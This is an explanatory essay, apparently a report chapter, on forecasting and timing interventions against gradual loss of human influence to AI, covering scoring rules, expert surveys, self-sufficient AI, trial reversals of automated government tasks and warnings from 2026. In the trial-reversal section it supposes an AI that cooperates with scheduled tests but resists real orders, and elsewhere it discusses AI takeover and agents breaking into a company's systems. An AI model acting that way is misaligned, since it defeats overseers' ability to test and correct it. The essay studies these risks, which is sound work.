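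Researchers could look for some of the difference in existing data by comparing recoveries in rentier states with recoveries elsewhere. If states that relied on oil revenue recovered much less often after similar declines, Kulveit and colleagues' argument would look stronger. If they recovered about as often, dependence on taxes would seem to matter less than the argument implies. Neither result would settle what happens when a state also needs no workers or soldiers, because even the richest oil states employ people to run ministries and guard rulers.

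## Forecasting a point of no return that cannot be observed

Political scientists can count how many democracies recovered because those recoveries have already happened. We can't do the same for a loss of influence that is still to come, so anyone who wants a date for it has to rely on forecasts, which are most useful when we can check how good the forecasters are.

### What makes a forecast scorable

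A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it happens and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't.

Forecasters do best under this rule if they report the probability they believe. Someone who thinks the probability is 30% and says so can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Saying 10% instead would worsen the expected score to 0.25.

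A forecasting question can resolve to 1 or 0 only if it has an observable event, a deadline, and a rule for who decides the answer and on what evidence. "When will humanity pass the point of no return?" has none of these. The date depends on who could act and how, and the crossing may not be noticeable at the time.

There may also be nobody who can judge whether the point of no return has passed. A later recovery would prove a forecast of permanent loss wrong, but nobody can confirm such a forecast while people might still recover. Forecasts that the point has passed can therefore be scored as wrong but never as right, so scoring would reward forecasters for denying that it has passed, whether or not it has.

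A panel of experts could vote on the answer in 2050, but experts' judgements of when an outcome became inevitable depend on the question's wording. If the gradual-failure stories are right, the panel might also get most of its information from the AI systems it was judging.

Precise rules also have a drawback, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Both groups' median forecast was a 50% chance by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026, and two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released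 the models. The rule worked as intended, but anyone who saw only that the question was still open would have missed a major government intervention.

### What surveys have asked

Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 come close to gradual disempowerment, but none of them forecasts irreversibility itself.

The closest survey took place in February 2026, when the organisers of a meeting for people who work on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with a range from 5% to 95%. The question specified permanent disempowerment but combined it with extinction, so the answers don't show how likely respondents thought each outcome was. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One didn't count a future in which humans' considered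 preferences still had a major influence, even if present-day humans were gone. A critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people who largely shared their outlook.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a broader group of 272 experts in late 2025. They judged 24 risks for the next five years in three rounds, so they could see each other's reasons and change their answers. One was loss of human agency and autonomy. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines this as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that diminish human control, which could leave people disempowered or less able to think for themselves.

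Assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Loss of agency was not among the only five risks above 10%, so its estimated chance was between 5% and 10%.

In this forecast, "catastrophic" covered very different outcomes, including more than a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses and a worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert who expected banks to lose that much by relying on faulty software could give the same answer as one who expected people to lose their influence permanently, so the percentages are not a forecast of gradual disempowerment alone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and they describe the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

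The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports on another survey, in which over half the respondents put the risk of a potentially catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they considered acceptable. The respondents, described in the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security*, included current and former officials, military officers and technical experts. The result is weak evidence of how large they think the risk is, because someone who thinks it is 2% and will accept 1% gives the same answer as someone who thinks it is 60% and will accept 10%.

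The Forecasting Research Institute's own question about catastrophe is easier to score because it counts deaths. It defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gives such an AI-related catastrophe a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, compared with 2% if progress is slow. But the definition excludes an outcome in which people live comfortably after losing all their influence.

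### AI that no longer needs people

One substitute for the point of no return is self-sufficient AI, a milestone that is easier to picture. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, proposed it in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. It would need to control enough robots, mines, chip factories and power stations to maintain and expand its hardware.

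Cotra prefers the term "self-sufficient AI" to "artificial general intelligence" because people interpret the vaguer term in very different ways and so don't notice how much they disagree. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by several decades about when AI will be self-sufficient. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics and self-driving cars, gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Six years earlier, he watched small robots deliver lunch on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't. He also thinks much of what chip workers know isn't in any textbook, so if they all disappeared and left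 their machines behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that more intelligent systems could work much of it out by trial and error.

The milestone matters for permanence because once AI is self-sufficient, a strike by everyone on Earth would not stop it.

But people could lose their influence long before then. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Lee can imagine AI running a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. Throughout that decade, a forecaster watching for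 self-sufficient AI would report that it hadn't arrived, even if people had already lost their influence.

The milestone could also cause a false alarm. AI systems that could survive without people might still do whatever people asked. People would then have lost a way to apply pressure, but not their influence.

Self-sufficiency is also harder to observe than the definition suggests, because nobody will test it by removing all the humans. Cotra expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody is sure how replaceable they are. She would therefore like someone to estimate how many people today's AI systems need and track the number over time. She guesses it is now tens of millions. If it fell to a few thousand, AI could need only a small group of people whom it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides.

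Lee doubts that thousands would be enough, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. The number of people needed would also depend on the length of time considered. A data centre might run for a week with nobody inside, but running it for ten years might take thousands of people, from electricians to chip makers.

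### Indicators of dependence and influence

*The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that no single indicator can capture the shift towards an economy in which AI systems and robots carry out much of the activity. It presents several together, including investment in AI, the share of firms that use it, robot installations and the electricity that data centres consume. These figures help measure how far AI has spread, but they are weak evidence about human influence, because a country could use AI in every factory and still have a parliament able to close those factories.

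The Forecasting Research Institute comes closer with a question based on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest will be classified that way by 2040. The question should have a clear answer because an outside organisation publishes the index. However, elections continue in Kulveit and colleagues' milder outcome, so a country might keep a good score for years after its people had lost their influence.

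Other measurements concern individuals. *Who's in Charge?* reports that in real conversations, AI assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions involving users' values, and users seemed to follow them word for word. In conversations users submitted as feedback, the potential for disempowerment became more common over time, but the cause is uncertain. People may have come to rely on assistants more, or different people may have started sending feedback.

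Similar evidence comes from a survey of 299 employees at British organisations that had introduced AI tools. Daily users reported the most deference to AI's answers and the most difficulty doing tasks without it. But the employees were surveyed only once and reported on themselves, so the results can't show that their skills had declined. Even if they had, that wouldn't necessarily mean the country had lost control of anything.

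A measure of current influence can't show whether a loss will last. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a single score doesn't show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. A score of 0.5 could describe a country where everyone has some say over the government, or one where a small elite has complete control and everyone else has none.

### Whether an institution could take a task back

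A forecaster could estimate recoverability more directly by naming an institution, a task it has handed to AI and a time limit. The forecast would be the chance that the institution, if ordered to take the task back, would succeed within that time.

We can score such a forecast only if somebody gives the order. If nobody does, we never learn whether the institution could have obeyed. The Forecasting Research Institute's questions about slow and rapid AI progress have the same limitation, because we can test only the forecasts for a scenario that happens.

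The orders that governments do give could also be unrepresentative. Suppose twenty countries have automated their tax offices, and ten of the offices could still go back to human staff. Governments are more likely to try when they expect to succeed, so they give the order to four of the ten capable offices and one of the other ten. Four of the five attempts succeed. A forecaster relying on these attempts would estimate that 80% of the offices could recover, when the true figure is 50%.

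The record could instead make reversal look harder than it is if governments attempted it only in emergencies. An office that tries to return to paper in the week its software collapses will probably do worse than one that plans the change for a year.

### Trial reversals

We could ask an institution to take a task back temporarily as a test, before a government needs it back. As a commenter on LessWrong put it, you can't tell whether an organisation can do something without trying it. If the invented country's parliament had told the tax office in year 13 to work by hand for a month, it would have discovered its loss of control two years earlier.

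Lithuania did something similar with its electricity grid, which was still part of a system controlled from Moscow. In April 2023 the operator disconnected the grid for several hours to check that it could run alone. In February 2025 the three Baltic states left the Russian system permanently.

A trial measures ability more directly than a survey or an index, but people can easily read too much into a pass. An office might get through a quiet week on overtime and then fail in a busy month. Thirty ministries might all pass with help from the same 200 engineers, who could not help all thirty at once. An AI system trying to keep control could cooperate with a scheduled test and resist a real order. A short trial also leaves out competition, which is central to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. A company can switch off its AI for a week without losing many customers, but perhaps not for five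 years.

A handful of passes is also weak statistical evidence. An institution that fails 26% of independent trials would still pass ten in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). So ten passes out of ten can't rule out a failure rate of one in four.

A failed trial of working without AI can mislead people into giving up, because an office that can't manage it next week may be able to after two years of hiring and training.

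### One vague question, rewritten

The question "When will Britain lose control of its tax system to AI for good?" is a smaller version of the one about humanity and has most of the same faults. The table gives three invented questions that forecasters could answer instead. HMRC, the British tax authority, had more than 60,000 staff in 2025. The National Audit Office checks public spending for Parliament.

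| Question | Resolves yes if | Resolves no if | Void if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will HMRC have fewer than 30,000 full-time-equivalent staff on 31 March 2032? | HMRC's annual report gives a figure below 30,000 | The report gives 30,000 or more | HMRC publishes no figure by the end of 2032 |
| If a minister orders HMRC in 2030 or 2031 to stop using AI to choose which tax returns to investigate, will it do so within 180 days? | The National Audit Office confirms that only staff choose the returns, and that HMRC opens at least 80% as many investigations a month as in the year before the order | Either condition is unmet after 180 days, or the minister withdraws the order | No minister gives the order |
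| In a trial before 2031, will HMRC staff assess 10,000 randomly chosen tax returns in 30 days without AI? | They finish in time and the National Audit Office finds errors in no more than 2% | They finish late or make more errors | HMRC holds no such trial |

The question about staff numbers will almost certainly get an answer, but that answer might tell us little about control. HMRC could keep 40,000 people who had forgotten how to assess a tax return, or cut its staff to 25,000 who could still do everything. The question about a minister's order bears much more directly on control, but it is also much more likely to end up void. The trial would show whether staff could do the work, but not whether HMRC would obey an order it disliked.

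None of these questions covers whether the loss is permanent. To get closer, forecasters could answer the question about the minister's order again with longer time limits. If they gave HMRC a 20% chance of success within 180 days, 60% within two years and 85% within ten, they would be expecting a slow but likely recovery. If they gave 5%, 6% and 6%, they would think that more time hardly helped, as we should expect if the loss were permanent. Only the 180-day forecasts could be scored soon, but forecasters who did well on many of those would deserve somewhat more trust about the longer periods.

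### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warnings in how a system behaves. A system close to certain kinds of hidden threshold recovers more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern known as critical slowing down. An overloaded canoe, for example, rolls back upright more slowly than a stable one, even if it never capsizes.

Let x be the distance between some quantity, such as the number of fish in a lake, and its usual level. In the simplest model,

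x(next period) = λ × x(this period) + a random shock

where λ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one period. If λ is 0.5, a disturbance of 10 shrinks to about 0.3 after five periods. If λ is 0.9, it is still 5.9. At the threshold λ reaches 1, and disturbances no longer fade.

Researchers can't observe λ directly, but they can estimate it from repeated measurements of x. The correlation between each value of x and the next, called autocorrelation, equals λ. The variance, which measures how widely x fluctuates, equals s² / (1 − λ²), where s² is the variance of the shocks. As λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of x roughly quadruples. Researchers calculate autocorrelation and variance over a moving window of data and treat a rise in both as a warning.

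This has worked in experiments. The ecologist Stephen Carpenter and his colleagues gradually added large predatory fish to an American lake dominated by small fish, and compared it with a nearby lake. In 2011 they reported that warning signs had appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing. In 2012 Lei Dai and colleagues found similar signs in laboratory yeast populations that they were pushing towards collapse. In both cases the researchers were causing the change, knew roughly where it would lead and could take frequent measurements.

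The warning signal can be absent when a large shock pushes a system across a boundary that wasn't getting closer. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen searched Greenland ice records for the signal in the periods before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age and didn't find it. It would also be absent in the invented country, where the last teacher retired on schedule and nothing had to fluctuate beforehand. In Park and colleagues' model, the simulated people lose their skills when AI capability is near 0.85, but the recovery rate near full human capability doesn't reach zero until AI capability reaches 1.

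False alarms also happen. Variance rises when shocks get bigger, even if the system is as stable as ever. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues studied stock markets before major crashes and found that variance rose but autocorrelation did not, so the crashes did not fit the pattern. Past collapses that seemed to come with a warning can also be misleading. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that sometimes collapsed by chance. When they selected only the runs that had collapsed, many seemed to show a warning, although the systems had not been approaching a threshold.

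Social data are particularly hard to forecast from because the series are short. Suppose a researcher has 20 yearly measurements of how often ministers overrule automated decisions, and estimates λ at 0.5. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, so the country might be very stable or close to a threshold. Monthly measurements would add limited information if the system takes years to recover from a disturbance, because consecutive months would be much alike.

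The method also assumes that conditions change slowly compared with how fast the system recovers, so that researchers can watch it recover several times as the threshold approaches. But AI companies release new models every few months. If a court system needs four years to clear the backlog after a strike, its software will have changed many times before anyone can tell whether it recovered more slowly than the last time.

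## When to intervene if the deadline is unknown

A government that can't tell how close a threshold is can still decide whether to act now or wait a year. To decide, it needs the probability that its chance to intervene will end during that year.

Suppose two advisers tell the invented country's parliament that its last chance to train a reserve of officials is probably about eight years away. One has seen the teachers' retirement dates and is certain of the year, so she thinks waiting a year is safe. The other thinks the chance could disappear at any time, with the same probability every year. That probability must be about 8% to add up to even odds over eight years, so he thinks waiting is already risky. The advisers have the same median date but should give parliament very different advice. Kokotajlo's recommendation to plan around the last useful day still holds, but the plan should use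 a probability for each year instead of a single day.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why it can be better to delay an irreversible decision, such as developing a wild area. Suppose a dam would be worth 20, and the valley it would flood is worth either 0 or 30, with equal probability. The valley is worth 15 on average, so building the dam looks better. But if a survey next year will reveal the valley's true value, the government can wait, then build the dam if the valley is worth 0 and keep the valley if it is worth 30. On average it gets 25, so waiting is better as long as the year's delay loses less than 5. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open "option value".

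If handing the courts over to software is irreversible, as building a dam can be, option value is a reason to keep human judges until people know more. But if a law against automation would be very hard to repeal, option value is also a reason to delay passing it.

Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something and can still act on it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why they often can't do both. While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. The invented country is an extreme case of Collingridge's dilemma. It has a cheap remedy in year 6, when there is no evidence yet, but no remedy is left by year 15, when there is plenty. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose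 mistakes people can discover and correct cheaply.

### A worked decision

The following numbers are invented. A government can spend 10 now to prevent a loss of 100, which threatens with a probability of 0.3. Never acting costs 30 on average, so acting now is better than that. But the government could also wait a year and find out whether the threat is real. If it isn't, the government saves its money. If it is, there is a probability q that it is now too late and the government loses 100. Otherwise it pays 10 and prevents the loss. The average cost of waiting is

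0.3 × (100q + 10(1 − q)) = 3 + 27q

| Chance that it is too late (q) | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.26 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 16.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 10 |

Acting now is better once q exceeds about 0.26, which is a fairly high threshold. A government that believed the second adviser's estimate of 8% a year should wait, even if it took the threat seriously.

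However, q has to cover the whole time until the answer is known. If finding out took four years instead of one, 8% a year would add up to 29%, and the government should act now. The size of the loss matters even more. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the government should act once q exceeded about 0.02. So two people who agree on how fast an opportunity is closing can still disagree about waiting, because one thinks a permanent loss of influence is much worse than the other does.

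If waiting reveals nothing, the government has no reason to delay. Next year it will know no more than it does today, and it may have lost its chance to intervene. It only has to decide whether to act at all, and with these costs it should act if the threat's probability is above 0.1.

Monitoring that often misses real threats may not be worth waiting for. Suppose a year of monitoring would detect a real threat only half the time and would never raise a false alarm. After a year with no alarm, the probability of a threat would fall from 0.30 to about 0.18, still above the 0.1 threshold for acting. The government should therefore act whether or not there is an alarm, so it has no reason to wait for the result. To be worth waiting for, the monitoring would have to detect at least about three-quarters of real threats. Few of the indicators described earlier are likely to be that reliable within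 a year, especially if people lose their influence long before they suffer visible harm.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses similar reasoning about slowing AI down. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have done little with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently by themselves, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

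A slowdown differs from the waiting in the worked example, where AI keeps spreading while the government decides. If a slowdown works, it gives people time to learn and also lowers q.

### When the intervention is hard to undo

Intervening can cause permanent losses too. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a slowdown delays a cure by a year, humanity still gets the cure, but for the people who die of the disease that year, the loss is as permanent as any in the gradual-failure stories.

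Intervening also gives someone power, which is harder to undo than a delay. The law Amodei wants would let regulators block a company from releasing, training or even internally using a model that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A government could misuse such an agency to try to stay in office permanently, and large companies could use it to keep out competitors. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to preserve America's monopoly. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but somebody does have to decide who may build the most powerful AI, and whoever decides will be very powerful.

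In the worked example, suppose the government can't reverse its intervention, and that this costs a further 10 if the threat isn't real. Acting now then costs 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17 on average, and is better than waiting only if q exceeds about 0.52. If the further cost is 30, acting now costs 31 on average. That is more than never acting, so waiting is better whatever q is.

People often argue that if a harm may be irreversible, we should not wait for proof before preventing it. This precautionary argument is strong when the prevention is easy to reverse. When the prevention is hard to reverse, people can use the same argument against it. For example, a powerful regulator might keep people from losing their influence to AI, but they might lose it to the regulator instead. Deciding whether to create the regulator then requires comparing how likely and how bad the two losses are.

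AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* makes a version of this objection. It argues that AI will probably resemble electricity or the internet, and that if it does, drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse. It recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. It also predicts that AI's largest effects will take decades, which would make q small in any one year.

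The reserve of officials is a good intervention on either view. It would be useful after a cyberattack or a long power cut even if AI never threatened human influence, and a later parliament could close it with one vote. A worldwide ban with its own inspectors would prevent more harm if the danger is real, but could do much more lasting damage if it isn't.

### Rules that don't need a date

A government could adopt a standing rule instead of deciding every year whether to intervene. Each of the four rules below depends on a different assumption about the threshold.

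| Rule | What it assumes about the threshold | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a safety margin | People know roughly where it is, and how wrong they might be | The estimate is wrong by more than the margin |
| Tie limits to indicators | Something measurable changes before society reaches it | The indicator changes too late, or nobody acts on it |
| Let delegations expire unless renewed | Society won't cross it between two renewals | Renewal becomes a formality |
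| Practise regularly without AI | Loss of skill is what brings it closer | People keep their skills but institutions stop obeying them |

A safety margin is useful when people can calculate the deadline. The invented country's parliament, for example, could have started training its reserve in year 4, with two years to spare, which would have covered some early retirements or a slow course. A margin is much less useful for a threshold such as the 0.85 that Park and colleagues derive from their model, because nobody knows whether real societies have such a threshold.

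Amodei favours limits tied to indicators. Under his proposal, the authorities would block models that passed certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Diario TI notes that he leaves the levels to an expert agency and gives no figures. Such limits target dangerous models and would do little about gradual failure, because a country could automate its courts, tax office and army with models below every limit. To prevent that, the limit has to apply to dependence on AI. For instance, a country that needs 800 people to run its offices by hand could forbid further automation once it had only 1,000 left.

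Expiry dates change what happens if politicians do nothing. Parliament could allow the courts to use software for five years, after which human judges would take over again unless Parliament voted for another five. Britain has controlled its army in a similar way since 1689, through laws that lapse unless Parliament renews them, originally about every year and now every five. Parliament now renews these laws routinely, and the same could easily happen with AI. There might also be no judges left by the fifth year. Letting the permission lapse would then close the courts, so Parliament would have to renew it. Expiry dates therefore work only if people can still do the job when the date arrives.

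Regular practice keeps people able to work without AI, and it helps wherever the threshold is. American aviation authorities already recommend that airline pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low. Park and colleagues write that doing 20% of tasks without AI would preserve most of human capability, but in the simulations described earlier, people who followed this rule still lost more than half of their capability.

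Unplanned interruptions have a similar effect in the simulations. Human capability ends at 0.127 on the model's scale from 0 to 1 if the AI never fails, and at 0.346 if the AI is unavailable a quarter of the time. These results are a reason to practise more, but not to choose any particular percentage. Practice also takes effort every week, and people may resent it when the software works perfectly.

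### Closing windows in 2026

In autumn 2026, several well-known people warned that time was running out. Their figures sound alike but refer to different things.

Amodei wrote in September that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it "bought us even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. The year or two is the time he hopes to gain, not a forecast of when time runs out. He mainly wants to protect developers' ability to make their models behave as intended.

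Amodei gives a nearer date for a different disaster. In July, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People could probably recover from that.

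He proposed three steps. The first is to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this is the only step the company can take alone. The second, coordination between companies in democratic countries, may need an exemption from competition law, and the third needs agreement with authoritarian governments. The "we" who must slow down is therefore several groups, and one may run out of time before another.

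In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he asks for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) says should give human researchers time to study each new model. The company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

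These measures would probably gain much less than a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a model of AI progress to estimate how far each would push back two milestones:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, required by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
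| 14 days' wait, used throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He puts the effect of the postponed training at only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are medians, and he stresses that those for the longer wait are very uncertain. On these estimates, delaying one activity by six weeks moves the deadline by less than six weeks.

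Lifland also doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks learning to build superintelligent AI safely will take many years, longer than America's lead over China, so he wants an international agreement and a pause in AI research while governments negotiate. In terms of the worked decision, he and Amodei disagree about how long people must wait for an answer.

Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, which cites NBC News. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Hinton was due to address the briefing on 16 September.

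Mint's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* presents the same words as his estimate of how long humans have to control AI, which is a much bigger claim. Congress could miss its chance to act while AI companies or other governments still had time. It could also miss that chance early, because legislation is slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

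Mint also describes a bill before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off dangerous systems. A law like this has option value because nobody has to decide now whether to use the switch. It would not have helped the invented country much, because by year 15 shutting down the software would have left nobody to run the offices.

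Hinton had been telling people that AI might become smarter than humans within ten years. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale" avertizează* reports that in November he spoke of 18 months instead, after hearing lectures by Paul Christiano, who wrote several of the gradual-failure stories. This shorter figure doesn't contradict Hinton's September answer, which was about the time left to pass laws. But it came from Christiano, so a politician who heard it from both men should count it as one forecast.

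La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over three years at 15% in September. In November he said that an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if laboratories built as fast as they could and nobody intervened. He may not have changed his mind, since the 15% could include the chance that people do intervene. A government deciding whether to intervene needs a figure that assumes nobody does, because the 0.3 in the worked decision is also the probability of a loss if nobody acts.

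Hinton spoke to European Union leaders in Dublin on 13 November, and NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026) reports that the leaders planned to return to the subject on 5 February 2027. Whether this twelve-week delay is reasonable depends on what they expect to learn and how likely they are to lose a useful option in the meantime.

Amodei and Hinton fear AI that rapidly improves itself, and Christiano described agents that come to treat people as obstacles. These dangers are mostly not gradual, so the dates in these warnings are poor evidence of how late a country could still take back its courts or tax office. But if they are right about the speed of AI progress, the pressure to automate those offices will also grow sooner.

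### Repeated warnings

People who hear too many last-chance warnings may stop listening. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blogger responding to Amodei's second essay complains of having "heard this song since 2019". The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, since it had already told investors so in a legal document. However, outsiders can't check the postponement because only the company knew the original date, and Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days before the essay appeared. These are good reasons to doubt how much the company sacrificed, but they don't show whether the danger is real.

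A poor forecasting record would be better evidence. Someone who thinks an opportunity has a 20% chance of closing each year should expect it to stay open for three years about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so three uneventful years don't discredit the forecast. Someone who gives a 50% chance each year should expect this only one time in eight. A listener who at first trusted the 50% forecaster and a 5% forecaster equally should trust the 5% forecaster about seven times as much if the opportunity is still open after three years.

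But that calculation works only if people can tell that the opportunity is still open. A correct warning about a hidden threshold can damage the credibility of the person who gives it as much as a false one. In the invented country, anyone who warned in year 6 that this was the last chance to act was right, but must have looked foolish by year 8, because parliament had just raised the fuel tax without difficulty.

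The words "last chance" make this worse. If a campaigner uses them in 2023, 2025 and 2026 about the same action by the same government, at least two of the warnings are wrong. A campaigner who says the chance of success has fallen from 60% to 45% can make a similar claim next year without contradiction. Not supporting every call for a slowdown also helps. As The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* points out, Amodei didn't sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. His change of position in 2026 is therefore more informative than a third or fourth appeal from someone who signed it.

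Governments can also rely less on warnings by making permissions expire. If parliament had let the invented country's tax office use its software for only five years from year 1, the permission would have lapsed in year 6 without a vote to renew it, even if nobody believed that this was the last chance to intervene.
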